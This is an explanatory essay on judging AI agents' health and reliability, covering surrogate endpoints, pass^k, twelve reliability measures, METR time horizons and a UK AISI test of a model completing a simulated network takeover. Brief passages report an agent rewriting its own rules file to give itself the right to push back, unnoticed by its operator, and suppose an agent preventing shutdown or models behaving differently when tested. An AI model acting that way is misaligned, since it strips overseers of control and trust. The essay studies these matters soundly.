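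Once the shop states the agent's purpose, it doesn't need a comparison group. If the purpose is to pay every valid claim once and no invalid ones, how often the agent fails is a matter of fact. The shop still makes a value judgement when it chooses the purpose, just as Kingma says Boorse does when he chooses the comparison groups. That is less of a problem for the shop, because nobody expects a refund policy to be value-free.

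### A healthy tiger

Health is good for the organism that has it, but not necessarily for others. Curing a sick tiger makes it more dangerous to nearby villagers.

If we applied Boorse's standard of survival and reproduction directly to AI, an agent that prevented its operator from switching it off would count as healthier. Nobody wants to build AI to that standard, so a useful definition of AI health has to replace the organism's goals with people's goals and specify whose goals count.

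Jeong describes an agent whose operator had let it edit the file that set out its personality and rules. Over 30 days the file changed 14 times, and the agent made 12 of the changes. It deleted the phrase "eager to please" and gave itself the right to push back against instructions. The operator had not noticed most of this. A doctor whose patient's personality changed over a month would ask whether the change was good for the patient, but for the agent the relevant question is whether the change was good for the operator and the people the agent dealt with. Jeong says the tools to judge such a case don't exist yet.

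The intended use doesn't settle whose interests count either. A shop might want an agent that refuses as many valid claims as it can get away with. An agent that did this dependably would be reliable from the shop's point of view but harmful to the customers. Reliability therefore contributes to safety only if the required behaviour is itself safe. Straub and colleagues distinguish operational fitness from normative divergence, which is the degree to which a system's behaviour departs from formal standards and from what the affected people find acceptable.

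### Looking inside

A doctor who suspects a heart fault listens to the chest and orders a scan rather than relying on the patient's time over two kilometres. The closest AI counterpart to these examinations is interpretability research, which studies the internal workings of models. Jeong has built an open-source tool, Neural MRI, that combines several interpretability techniques. It maps a model's structure, summarises its weights (the numbers it learned in training), records which parts are active on a given prompt, and disturbs parts of the model to see whether the output changes.

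In one experiment, Jeong gave Gemma the prompt "The capital of France is" and disturbed it in 30 ways, for example by switching off a component or doubling its output. The model's top prediction was the word "a" every time, which Jeong takes as a sign of a robust architecture. The version that Google had trained to follow instructions correctly answered "Paris" but was more fragile, since 8 of 24 disturbances changed its answer to a formatting symbol. After the same kind of training, the number of disturbances that changed the answer fell from 4 to 2 out of 24 in Llama and stayed at 3 in Qwen.

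Jeong's explanation is that training builds a new, fragile route to the answer if the model has none, strengthens a weak route, and changes a strong one little. He therefore thinks scans can predict which models further training will damage. This would be useful to developers, but Jeong derived the rule from the same three model families it explains, so it needs a test on others. All three are also tiny by current standards.

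A bigger obstacle to using such scans as a doctor would is that nobody has followed models in use for long enough to say which patterns of activity precede serious failures. High blood pressure is a useful sign because researchers have followed people for decades and seen what happened to them. Jeong admits that Neural MRI grades its findings without established normal ranges, and that it can't diagnose a model.

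It also examines only the model. The refund agent's double payments might come from the software around it, and then a scan of the weights would look normal. The shop would do better to search its payment log for two identical transfers a minute apart. Logs, tool calls and error messages are internal signs too, and they are much easier to read than weights.

### A patient or a drug?

A runner has the same body in every race, but with AI it is hard to say what exactly would be healthy. The same model may answer refund requests at one company and summarise medical notes at another, with different instructions, tools and permissions. In a survival game that Jeong ran with AI agents, Mistral's model survived 95% of the time with one assigned persona and 15% with another. A supplier may also replace the model and keep the name. The best candidate for being called healthy is the whole deployed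 system, in one version and one setting.

Published attempts to apply medicine to AI mostly treat the model as a patient. *Medicine for artificial intelligence* (2025), by researchers in Tokyo and New Delhi, defines a disease as any classifiable AI anomaly. It proposes a manual, modelled on the one psychiatrists use, that lists 45 disorders with diagnostic criteria and suggested treatments for each. For example, the manual splits "hallucination" into several conditions with different causes. The researchers hope it will support routine "AI health checks" before release.

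Good names for failures would help people compare incidents. But defining a disease as an anomaly again raises the question of what is normal, which the researchers don't answer. They compiled the manual from incident databases, papers and news reports, with drafting help from language models and without agreement among experts. They haven't yet measured whether two people examining the same failure would give it the same diagnosis, so we don't know whether the manual has even the measurement reliability that a benchmark usually has.

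*Model Medicine* is more ambitious, with 15 subdisciplines and five layers of diagnosis, and Jeong is open about how much of it exists. Neural MRI is working software, and a behavioural framework draws on 60 controlled experiments with 720 agents. A test of model temperament has had only initial case studies. The layers the shop would need most, which would examine a model's instructions and tools, how these interact with the model, and change over time, are still only ideas.

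Jeong first diagnosed Mistral's model with a disorder based on the survival game, then withdrew the diagnosis. He reasoned that a cardiologist wouldn't diagnose heart disease solely from an irregular heartbeat on a treadmill. He now calls a pattern a disorder only if, among other things, it persists outside the conditions that triggered it.

Ratti and Zuchowski compare building an AI system to developing a drug, which seems the better comparison. A drug works only at certain doses, on certain schedules, and for certain patients, and clinical research consists largely of finding those limits. They think developers should gather similar information about an AI system: the conditions under which it works, its measured performance (including for subgroups of people), and its purpose. They distinguish a system's reliability in its original context from its reliability in a new one. A buyer can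 judge its reliability in the new context only by comparing the two contexts.

Their framework is philosophical, and they support it with past failures rather than a trial of their own. One is a 2020 study that claimed to detect cancer from traces of microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Later researchers showed that the results came from errors in the data. Some of the microbes had been found only in extreme environments, never in humans, so a biologist who looked at the list could have become suspicious without questioning the accuracy figures.

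If a model is like a drug, it makes sense to judge it by what happens to the people who use it, and to reassess it when the setting changes. The comparison is limited because, unlike a pill, a model can be changed overnight without notice and may behave differently because it is being tested.

### The drugs that steadied the heartbeat

Drug researchers often can't wait years to see who dies, so they measure a quicker stand-in, called a surrogate endpoint. *Predictions as Surrogates* (2025) gives the example of an enzyme level in the blood, used to estimate how much heart muscle a patient has lost. A benchmark score plays the same role when a company uses it in place of a field trial. According to *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026), surrogates have a "notorious history of failures".

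The best-known failure is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s. Many people have extra heartbeats after a heart attack, and those with frequent extra beats are more likely to die suddenly. Doctors prescribed several drugs that suppress the extra beats, hoping to save lives. The investigators first checked that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patients who responded to take either the drug or a placebo. More patients died on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo, and the investigators stopped that part of the trial early.

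The drugs suppressed the extra beats, as doctors intended, but they could still increase deaths. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 10 in 100 patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 5 in 100 without them, and that suppressing the beats would prevent the difference. If the drug also kills 8 in 100 by some other route, deaths rise from 10 to 13 in 100, even though the heart monitor shows that the extra beats are gone.

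So a surrogate can predict who will die and still be a poor guide to which drugs save lives. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a condition that rules out drug effects that bypass the surrogate: once we know the surrogate's value for a patient, whether she took the drug should make no difference to her outcome. In CAST, it made a great difference. A benchmark can go wrong in the same way if a change to an AI system raises the score and also has an effect the benchmark doesn't measure. Suppose a new version of the refund agent solves more test cases because it asks fewer questions. It may also pay more fraudsters if those questions used to deter them.

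### When may a score stand in for the outcome?

*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies this literature to AI products. Its running example is a customer-support agent much like the shop's. In the offline test, a judge scores whether sampled replies resolve the customer's problem. The real outcome is whether the problem stays resolved for seven days without a human's help. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, argues that a team should check whether its past changes that raised the test score also improved the outcome. Knowing that the judge agrees with human raters, or that better models generally score higher, doesn't help much.

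Let X be the change in the test score that the team measures for a new version, τ the unknown true change in the outcome, C the class of comparable changes, and α the risk the team will accept. It can release the version without a live trial only if

P(τ ≤ 0 | X = x, C) ≤ α

In words, given this gain in the score, the chance that customers gain nothing or are worse off must be small enough.

In Schultzberg's illustrative example, the true effects of changes on the score average a gain of 0.5 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points, and their effects on real resolutions average a gain of 0.05 points, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The correlation between the two effects is about 0.77, which most teams would be very happy with, and the test has a standard error of 1 point. If all the quantities are normally distributed, about 43% of changes do not help customers. A version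 that gains one point on the test still has about a 33% chance of not helping them. That chance falls to 5% only when the gain is about 3.8 points, which few versions will reach.

The link can be much weaker in real data. Schultzberg tried the method on 183 interventions from the Upworthy Research Archive, and his illustrative rule sent all of them to a live trial.

The condition also depends on the class C. The next change has to come from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg calls his strongest assumption. A team that has only adjusted its agent's instructions has learned little about the effect of replacing the model. If a developer starts to train on the benchmark's own tasks, the old relationship between score and outcome may no longer hold. If a language model does the judging, it must be equally accurate on the old version and the new one. A judge that gives long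 replies higher scores may rate a wordier agent above one that helps more people. A larger test would then make the team more confident in the wrong result.

All this concerns whether a new version is better than the old one. A shop that is about to deploy its first agent needs to know whether the agent is good enough, which requires something stricter. Let H be the harm the agent will do per thousand requests, L the most the shop and its customers can accept, and s the agent's benchmark score. The benchmark could stand in for a field trial if

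P(H > L | score = s, C) ≤ α

where C is now a class of comparable deployments. To estimate this probability, somebody must have recorded both the score and the harm in many such deployments. More benchmark questions can't supply the missing half of the data. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, make a similar point about medicine. Researchers can check whether a benchmark's conversations resemble real ones by collecting real conversations, but to learn whether good answers lead to good decisions they have to observe what people do next.

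A benchmark that meets the condition today may stop meeting it later. Once a team releases high-scoring versions without a live trial, it no longer learns how those versions would perform in one, so the relationship can stop holding without anyone noticing. Schultzberg recommends that the team pick some of these versions at random and run the trial anyway.

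## How is reliability measured separately from capability?

A tester who can't run a field trial can learn more from a benchmark by running every task several times. One run per task gives only an average score, and two systems with the same average can behave very differently.

Suppose the shop tests two refund agents on 100 tasks. Agent A always solves the same 90 tasks and never solves the other 10. Agent B has a 90% chance of solving any task on each attempt. Both average 90%. If the shop repeats the test, A fails the same 10 tasks again, while B fails about 10 tasks that are mostly different from last time.

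Two measures tell A and B apart. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Testers average both over the tasks. If pₜ is the chance of success on task t, T is the number of tasks, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = (1/T) Σₜ [1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ]

pass^k = (1/T) Σₜ pₜᵏ

| | Average score | pass@8 | pass^8 |
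|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| System B | 0.90 | nearly 1 | 0.43 |

Extra attempts don't change A's score. B will almost certainly solve any task at least once in eight attempts, since the chance of eight failures is 0.1⁸, or one in a hundred million. But its chance of solving the task all eight times is only 0.9⁸, or 43%. A and B are the two extremes, so any system that averages 90% has a pass^8 between 0.43 and 0.90.

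The formulas are valid only if the attempts are independent, and *ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that they often aren't. For example, if the shop makes all eight runs while the payment server is slow, they may all fail.

Pass^8 applies only to eight attempts at the *same* task. If eight customers arrive with requests picked at random from the 100, each has a 90% chance of a correct decision from either agent, so the chance that all eight get one is 43% for both A and B.

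### Which system is easier to guard against?

A's failures are easier to guard against because the shop can find out in advance where they occur. After a few runs, the shop can see that A has never solved ten of the tasks. If those tasks have something in common, say that the customer paid with a gift card, the shop can send all gift-card requests to a clerk and leave the rest to the agent. If a clerk costs $5 per request and the shop gets 10,000 requests a day, sending clerks the 10% that A can't handle would cost $5,000 a day. B could fail on any request, so clerks would have to check all 10,000 decisions, which would cost $50,000 a day.

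This works only if A's failures follow a pattern that the shop can recognise in new requests. A's failures are also worse for the people they affect, because a customer who tries again gets the same wrong answer. A fraudster who finds a trick that works on A can use it every day. The same trick would work on B only some of the time, although eight tries would still give him a 57% chance of at least one payout.

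B does better than A when it can easily make more than one attempt. If the shop has B decide each request three times before paying anything, and follows the majority, it will get 97.2% of decisions right, as long as the attempts fail independently. Voting doesn't improve A's results. If there is also a way to recognise a correct answer, B can keep trying until it finds one, and it will solve almost everything. Programmers can sometimes check answers by running tests on the code. This approach is less useful for refunds, because a shop with software that could recognise a correct decision would have little need for the agent.

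### Where pass^k came from

Programmers were already using pass@k to evaluate systems that write code. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k because a customer-service agent usually gets only one chance with each customer.

τ-bench has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each, a language model plays the customer and follows written instructions. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but if she can do only one of these, she prefers whichever saves her more money. The agent being tested has a policy document and software tools for reading and changing the company's database. When the conversation ends, a program checks whether the database matches the single correct outcome and whether the agent gave the customer the information she needed.

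The request and the database stay the same in every run, but the conversation changes, so repeated runs show whether the agent can handle the same request however the customer words it. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can pass the check even if it breaks the policy by returning an item without first asking the customer to confirm.

GPT-4o, the best model tested, solved 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was below 25%. A model like B, with the same 61% chance on every task, would have had a pass^8 of about 2%, and one like A would have had 61%. So GPT-4o was in between, solving some tasks nearly every time and many only sometimes.

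Later versions of τ-bench make the simulated customers more demanding. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), τ²-bench adds 114 telecom tasks and lets the customer use tools too, as people do when they follow instructions from technical support. τ-trait gives the customers different personas and has 218 tasks in retail, airlines, telecom and telehealth. *CAST* (2026) uses pass^k to score agents on both τ-trait and the original τ-bench.

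Newer models still show large gaps between the two measures. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times per model. Kimi K3 solved 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 86.8% at least once and had a pass^20 of 22.0%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth on average score, with 58.3%, yet its pass^20 of 46.9% was second only to Claude Opus 5's 47.5%. Astra resembles A because it solves nearly half of the tasks almost every time and rarely solves many of the others, while Kimi K3 is more like B.

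A developer may find Kimi K3's result encouraging, because further training might make the successful attempts more common. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) cautions that pass@k neither predicts nor limits what a model will achieve after such training. A shop choosing an agent today should give more weight to pass^20.

A model can also be steady on one kind of task and erratic on another. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gave agents three attempts at each of its analytical tasks. On a group labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it got each task right on all three attempts or on none. GLM-5.3-Flash was unreliable on that group and steadier on one labelled "go", while Claude Sonnet 5 was unreliable on "go" and steadier on "stop".

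### Estimates from a handful of runs

Testers never know pₜ exactly, so they have to estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If a system succeeds in c of n runs on a task, Yao and colleagues estimate

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The first formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded, and the second the share in which at least one did.

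These estimates are right on average but can be far off for a single task. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, which gives an estimated pass^8 of 1/45, or 2.2%. *AgentWorld* interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. Repeated tests of ten runs would give estimates of 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%, and the average over many tests would be about 17%. *AgentWorld*'s interpretation also assumes that all eight users make the same request.

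*One Success Isn't Reliability* instead raises the observed success rate to the power k, so a task with 19 successes in 20 runs still contributes 0.36 to pass^20. As a result, GPT-5.2's reported pass^20 is 11.75%, although it solved only 44 of the 507 tasks (8.7%) in all 20 runs. It solved another 386 tasks in only some runs and 77 in none.

Neither estimate separates consistency from capability. An agent that always solves the same 60 tasks and never the other 40 has a pass^8 of 0.60, which is higher than B's 0.43 even though B solves far more tasks on average. An agent can also raise its pass^8 just by learning to solve more tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^1 to measure capability and pass^n, over all n runs, to measure reliability, but pass^n depends heavily on pass^1.

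### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) try to separate reliability from capability more cleanly in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and other systems that can kill people, and found four recurring concerns: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They then defined twelve measures, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher means more reliable.

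*Consistency* is whether an agent behaves the same way when nothing has changed. The main measure is outcome consistency. If p̂ₜ is the share of runs on task t that succeed, then

outcome consistency = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)²

The formula doubles the success rate p on each task, subtracts one, squares the result, and averages over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. System A therefore scores 1, and B scores (1.8 − 1)², or 0.64. The formula comes from the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25. Dividing the variance by this maximum and subtracting the result from one gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which equals (2p − 1)².

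An agent that fails every task also gets 1, so this measure needs to be read alongside accuracy. Running each task only a few times also makes agents look more consistent than they are. With five runs per task, B would average about 0.71 instead of 0.64, and an agent that succeeds at random half the time would get about 0.2 instead of 0.

Two more measures compare the steps an agent takes on different runs. Suppose the refund agent looks up the order, checks the policy and pays, but on the next run checks the policy before looking up the order. It gets a perfect 1 for the mix of actions because both runs contain the same ones. The researchers calculate this score as one minus the average difference between the mixes in each pair of runs (the Jensen-Shannon divergence). To score the order of actions, they count the fewest steps they must insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into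 the other, divide by the length of the longer sequence, and subtract the result from one. Here two of the three steps need replacing, so the agent gets 0.33.

The order can matter a great deal, for instance if an agent sometimes opens an account before verifying the customer's identity. But variety may be good in creative work, and Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out these two measures when it is.

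The fourth measure is resource consistency, which concerns how much money, time and computing the agent uses:

resource consistency = exp(−average of σ/μ)

where μ is the mean use of a resource over repeated runs and σ is its standard deviation. If the only resource is money, and a request costs 10 cents on average with a standard deviation of 5 cents, the result is 0.61.

*Robustness* is how well the agent keeps working when something changes. All three measures have the same form:

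robustness = min(accuracy after the change / normal accuracy, 1)

The changes are faults in the agent's tools, new data formats or tool names, and reworded instructions with the same meaning. An agent whose score drops from 80% to 72% when customers phrase their requests differently gets 0.9 (72/80).

*Predictability* is whether the agent knows when it is likely to fail. After each task, the researchers ask it how confident it is that it succeeded. Calibration compares these answers with the results. They sort the tasks into groups by stated confidence and calculate

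calibration = 1 − Σ_b (n_b/N) |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where n_b is the number of tasks in group b, N the total, ȳ_b the group's success rate and c̄_b its average confidence. Discrimination takes every possible pair of one success and one failure and counts how often the agent was more confident in the success. A third measure combines the two, using the Brier score:

predictability = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

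where cᵢ is the confidence in task i and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

If A and B both report 90% confidence every time, both are perfectly calibrated, but those reports don't help the shop decide which cases to check. A could in principle do much better by learning to identify its ten bad tasks and reporting no confidence on them. B would have to detect when a particular attempt is going wrong, which seems harder, since the same task went well yesterday.

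*Safety* here has the narrow sense of how often an agent breaks the rules and how much harm results. Compliance is the share of tasks without a violation. For each task with one, the researchers take the most serious violation and give it a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Harm severity is one minus the average weight, so a higher score means milder harm. They combine the two as

safety = 1 − (1 − compliance)(1 − harm severity)

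which is one minus the chance of a violation times its expected severity.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of its outcome, action and resource measures, while predictability uses only the Brier measure. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average would hide the danger of an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster the other 1%.

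The same worry seems to apply to the other three. An agent that copes perfectly with broken tools but can't tell when it is wrong could still get a respectable average. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) keeps all the measures separate and recommends that organisations set a minimum for each before testing starts. This would suit the shop better, because a strength in one area couldn't make up for a dangerous weakness in another.

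### What 15 models showed

The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, so it doesn't include the newest flagships. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, working with files and reasoning in several steps, and on τ-bench's airline tasks. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Each model attempted every task five times, with the randomness in its word choice set to zero where the provider allowed it.

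Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, while overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. *New Paper*, the team's announcement of a February 2026 draft with 14 models, had already called the gains modest.

Outcome consistency stayed low for all models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models can solve a task in more ways. Agents generally took similar types of action across runs but in different orders. Calibration improved markedly in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where newer models estimate their overall success rate more accurately but are no better at identifying which answers are wrong.

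Many models performed worse when their instructions were reworded, but few did when faults were injected or formats changed. Rabanser and colleagues find this pattern counterintuitive. The design of the fault test may partly explain it. The test software injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, it then retries each failed call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. Only about 2% of calls would then reach the agent as failures. An hour-long outage of a shop's payment system would be much harder for its agent to handle.

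Recent models violated rules less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund.

Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results for each model. The results below are for two OpenAI models on the airline tasks, and come from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*. GPT-5.2 came out in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

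| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.872 | 1.000 |
| Compliance | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Harm severity (higher is milder) | 0.375 | 0.400 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |

GPT-5.5 is far more accurate, and its confidence is a much better guide to when it is wrong, but it is only slightly more consistent and broke the rules about as often. With only 26 tasks, small differences such as the one in compliance may be due to chance. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency of 0.61 on the GAIA questions, compared with 0.84 on the airline tasks, so a buyer can't assume that a reliability score for one kind of work applies to another.

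The model's high combined safety score of 0.96 is based on a violation in 6.4% of tasks, with an average severity of 0.6, slightly above the weight for a medium violation. At a 6.4% violation rate, the shop would still have 640 violations a day.

### How separate are the measures?

Rabanser and colleagues note that they used only two benchmarks, with one harness for each, and that other harnesses might give quite different results. They also note that setting the randomness to zero may make the agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that give the best accuracy.

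GPT-4o, a language model, judged the rule violations and their severity. It is older than most of the models it judged, and the researchers acknowledge that using a language model as a judge has its own reliability problems. They hope to add safety metrics that people have validated or that need no judge.

They also admit that their choice of measures is subjective, as the severity weights show. The judge rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 3.5 to 5.5 as medium and 6 to 8, which includes exposing personal data, as high. But the formula treats scores up to 5.5 as low and scores above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, so a leak of a customer's personal data would usually get a weight of 0.5. A stricter company might give it a weight of 1, which would lower the safety scores even if the agents behaved the same way.

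Separating reliability from capability is the hardest part, and Rabanser and colleagues say their approach is one of several possible. Some of their measures still depend on accuracy. An agent that averages 90% can't have an outcome consistency below B's 0.64, whereas one that averages 50% can score anything from 0 to 1. The Brier measure has a similar problem. An agent that is right half the time and always says "50%" gets 0.75, while one that is right 90% of the time and always says "90%" gets 0.91. Both are equally well calibrated, but the more accurate one gets a higher score for predictability. Part of GPT-5.5's gain in overall reliability may therefore reflect a gain in accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues concede that reliability and capability would coincide at 100% accuracy, though they think current models are far from that.

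Errors in the benchmark can also distort these measures. When Rabanser and colleagues put the 24 faulty airline tasks back in, calibration got worse for most agents. An agent that solves a task and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. None of the twelve measures gives that probability. To calculate it, a tester must specify what counts as a failure, how often each kind of request comes in, and the operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that nobody can yet specify these for agents in general, since an agent may meet almost any web page, tool or instruction. They call their measures a "working operationalization", a practical substitute until the theory is developed. The shop is better placed to calculate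 the probability, because it can define a wrong refund and count its own requests.

### Three successes in ten attempts

A system's most dangerous capabilities and its reliability in use are separate concerns, and the same test results can be worrying on both counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network to test whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. A full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that it would take people 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

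Three complete attacks are enough to show that the model has a dangerous capability, because an attacker doesn't need every attempt to work. At a 30% success rate, someone who attacked ten networks like this one would have a 97% chance of taking over at least one.

A security company that wanted to sell full attack simulations would find the same model unfit for the job, since it would fail to finish seven in ten. Its chance of finishing three in a row would be under 3%.

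Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. But both conclusions hold across that range. At 7%, an attacker with ten targets would still have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, and at 65%, the security company would still fail about one client in three.

AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms, so the result does not show that the model could take over a well-defended company. On a real network, a failed first attempt might alert the defenders and make the next nine less likely to succeed. The attempts would then no longer be independent, and the 97% would be too high.

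AISI tested a newer version of the model a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) quotes AISI's report that this version finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10. Its outcome consistency on the task fell from 0.16 to 0.04, because 6 in 10 is closer to an even chance than 3 in 10. By that measure alone, the newer version was less reliable, although it would succeed twice as often for an attacker or for the security company.

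## Do more capable systems become more reliable and safer?

If a future version of Claude Mythos completes AISI's simulated attack in ten out of ten attempts, and keeps doing so, it won't need a separate measure of consistency. The same applies to an agent that handles a shop's refunds. If it never makes a mistake, it is both perfectly capable and perfectly reliable, and if it makes very few, it is close to both. So perhaps the shop can skip the reliability measures, buy the agent with the best capability scores, and replace it with a better one next year.

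A stronger version of this argument starts from long tasks. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and one uncorrected mistake at any step ruins it. An agent that finishes the job half the time must get each step right about 99.3% of the time, since 0.993¹⁰⁰ is about one half. A benchmark of long tasks therefore tests reliability too, and more strictly than a benchmark of short tasks. If agents can finish longer and longer jobs, they must be making fewer uncorrected mistakes per step, so they should also become more reliable at short jobs like issuing a refund.

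METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tracked the length of these jobs. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) attributes the growth in length mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to their mistakes. If the argument is right, separate reliability tests are redundant, or soon will be. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, which is evidence against the argument, but their measures rest on debatable choices, and METR's data allow a more direct check.

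### What a time horizon is

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that it predicts a system will complete with 50% probability. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR hires professionals, mostly with several years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and times them on most of its tasks. It runs each AI model six times on every task. Then it fits a logistic curve, which predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. We can write the curve as

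p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% horizon, and β says how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve.

The 2025 paper found that the 50% horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months.

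Even at a model's 50% horizon, its success depends on the task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. That puts it between system A, which always solves the same tasks, and system B, which may fail on any of them. The argument about 100 steps assumes a system like B. A task that GPT-5 fails every time probably contains a step it can't do, in which case its overall success rate is a poor measure of how often it makes mistakes on the steps it can do.

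### Seven seconds or four minutes?

A shop that handles 10,000 refunds a day needs a success rate far above 50%. METR's curve has a value for every success rate, including 99%.

On METR's original set of tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. The second figure gives us β:

(27/289)^β = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so β ≈ 0.585

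For 99% success, we then need

(t/289)^0.585 = 1/0.99 − 1 ≈ 0.0101, so t ≈ 0.11 minutes

That is about 7 seconds, and not many seven-second jobs are worth giving to an agent.

A different curve gives a much longer time. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human task time. Its success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

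p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Forethought's web edition of the paper, *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, offers one rationale for the half-life model, that a task may consist of many steps, any of which could end the attempt. This is the earlier 100-step argument with minutes in place of steps. For Opus 4.5, the model puts the 99% horizon at 289 × log₂(1/0.99), or about 4 minutes, which is nearly 40 times the logistic curve's estimate.

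The constant-rate model does badly at 80%, where it predicts a horizon of 93 minutes and METR estimates 27. METR's estimate also comes from a fitted curve, but estimating an 80% horizon takes far fewer tasks than estimating a 99% one.

Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve. With h as the 50% horizon, we can write it as

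p(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

This is the constant-rate model when k is 1, but when k is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found k below 1 for every AI model, usually around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. This may be because tasks differ. If some contain an obstacle that stops the agent early, the attempts still going after an hour will mostly be on tasks without one.

The table shows these curves applied to Opus 4.5, all with the same 50% horizon. The last column is based on 10,000 tasks that would each take a person five minutes.

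| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures in 10,000 five-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 27 min | 7 s | 850 |
| Constant failure rate | 93 min | 4 min | 120 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 44 min | 15 s | 590 |
| Weibull through both METR values (k ≈ 0.48) | 27 min | 2.5 s | 950 |

Refunds aren't software tasks, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, a shop that relied on the wrong curve could have 850 failures a day when it expected 120.

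The logistic and Weibull curves fit the data too similarly for fit to settle which to use. According to Ord, the logistic fits slightly better, but he slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data. In Hamilton's analysis, the Weibull's 99% horizon is only a twentieth as long as the logistic's. (The gap in the table is smaller because the last row has to pass through the same two values as METR's curve.) Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

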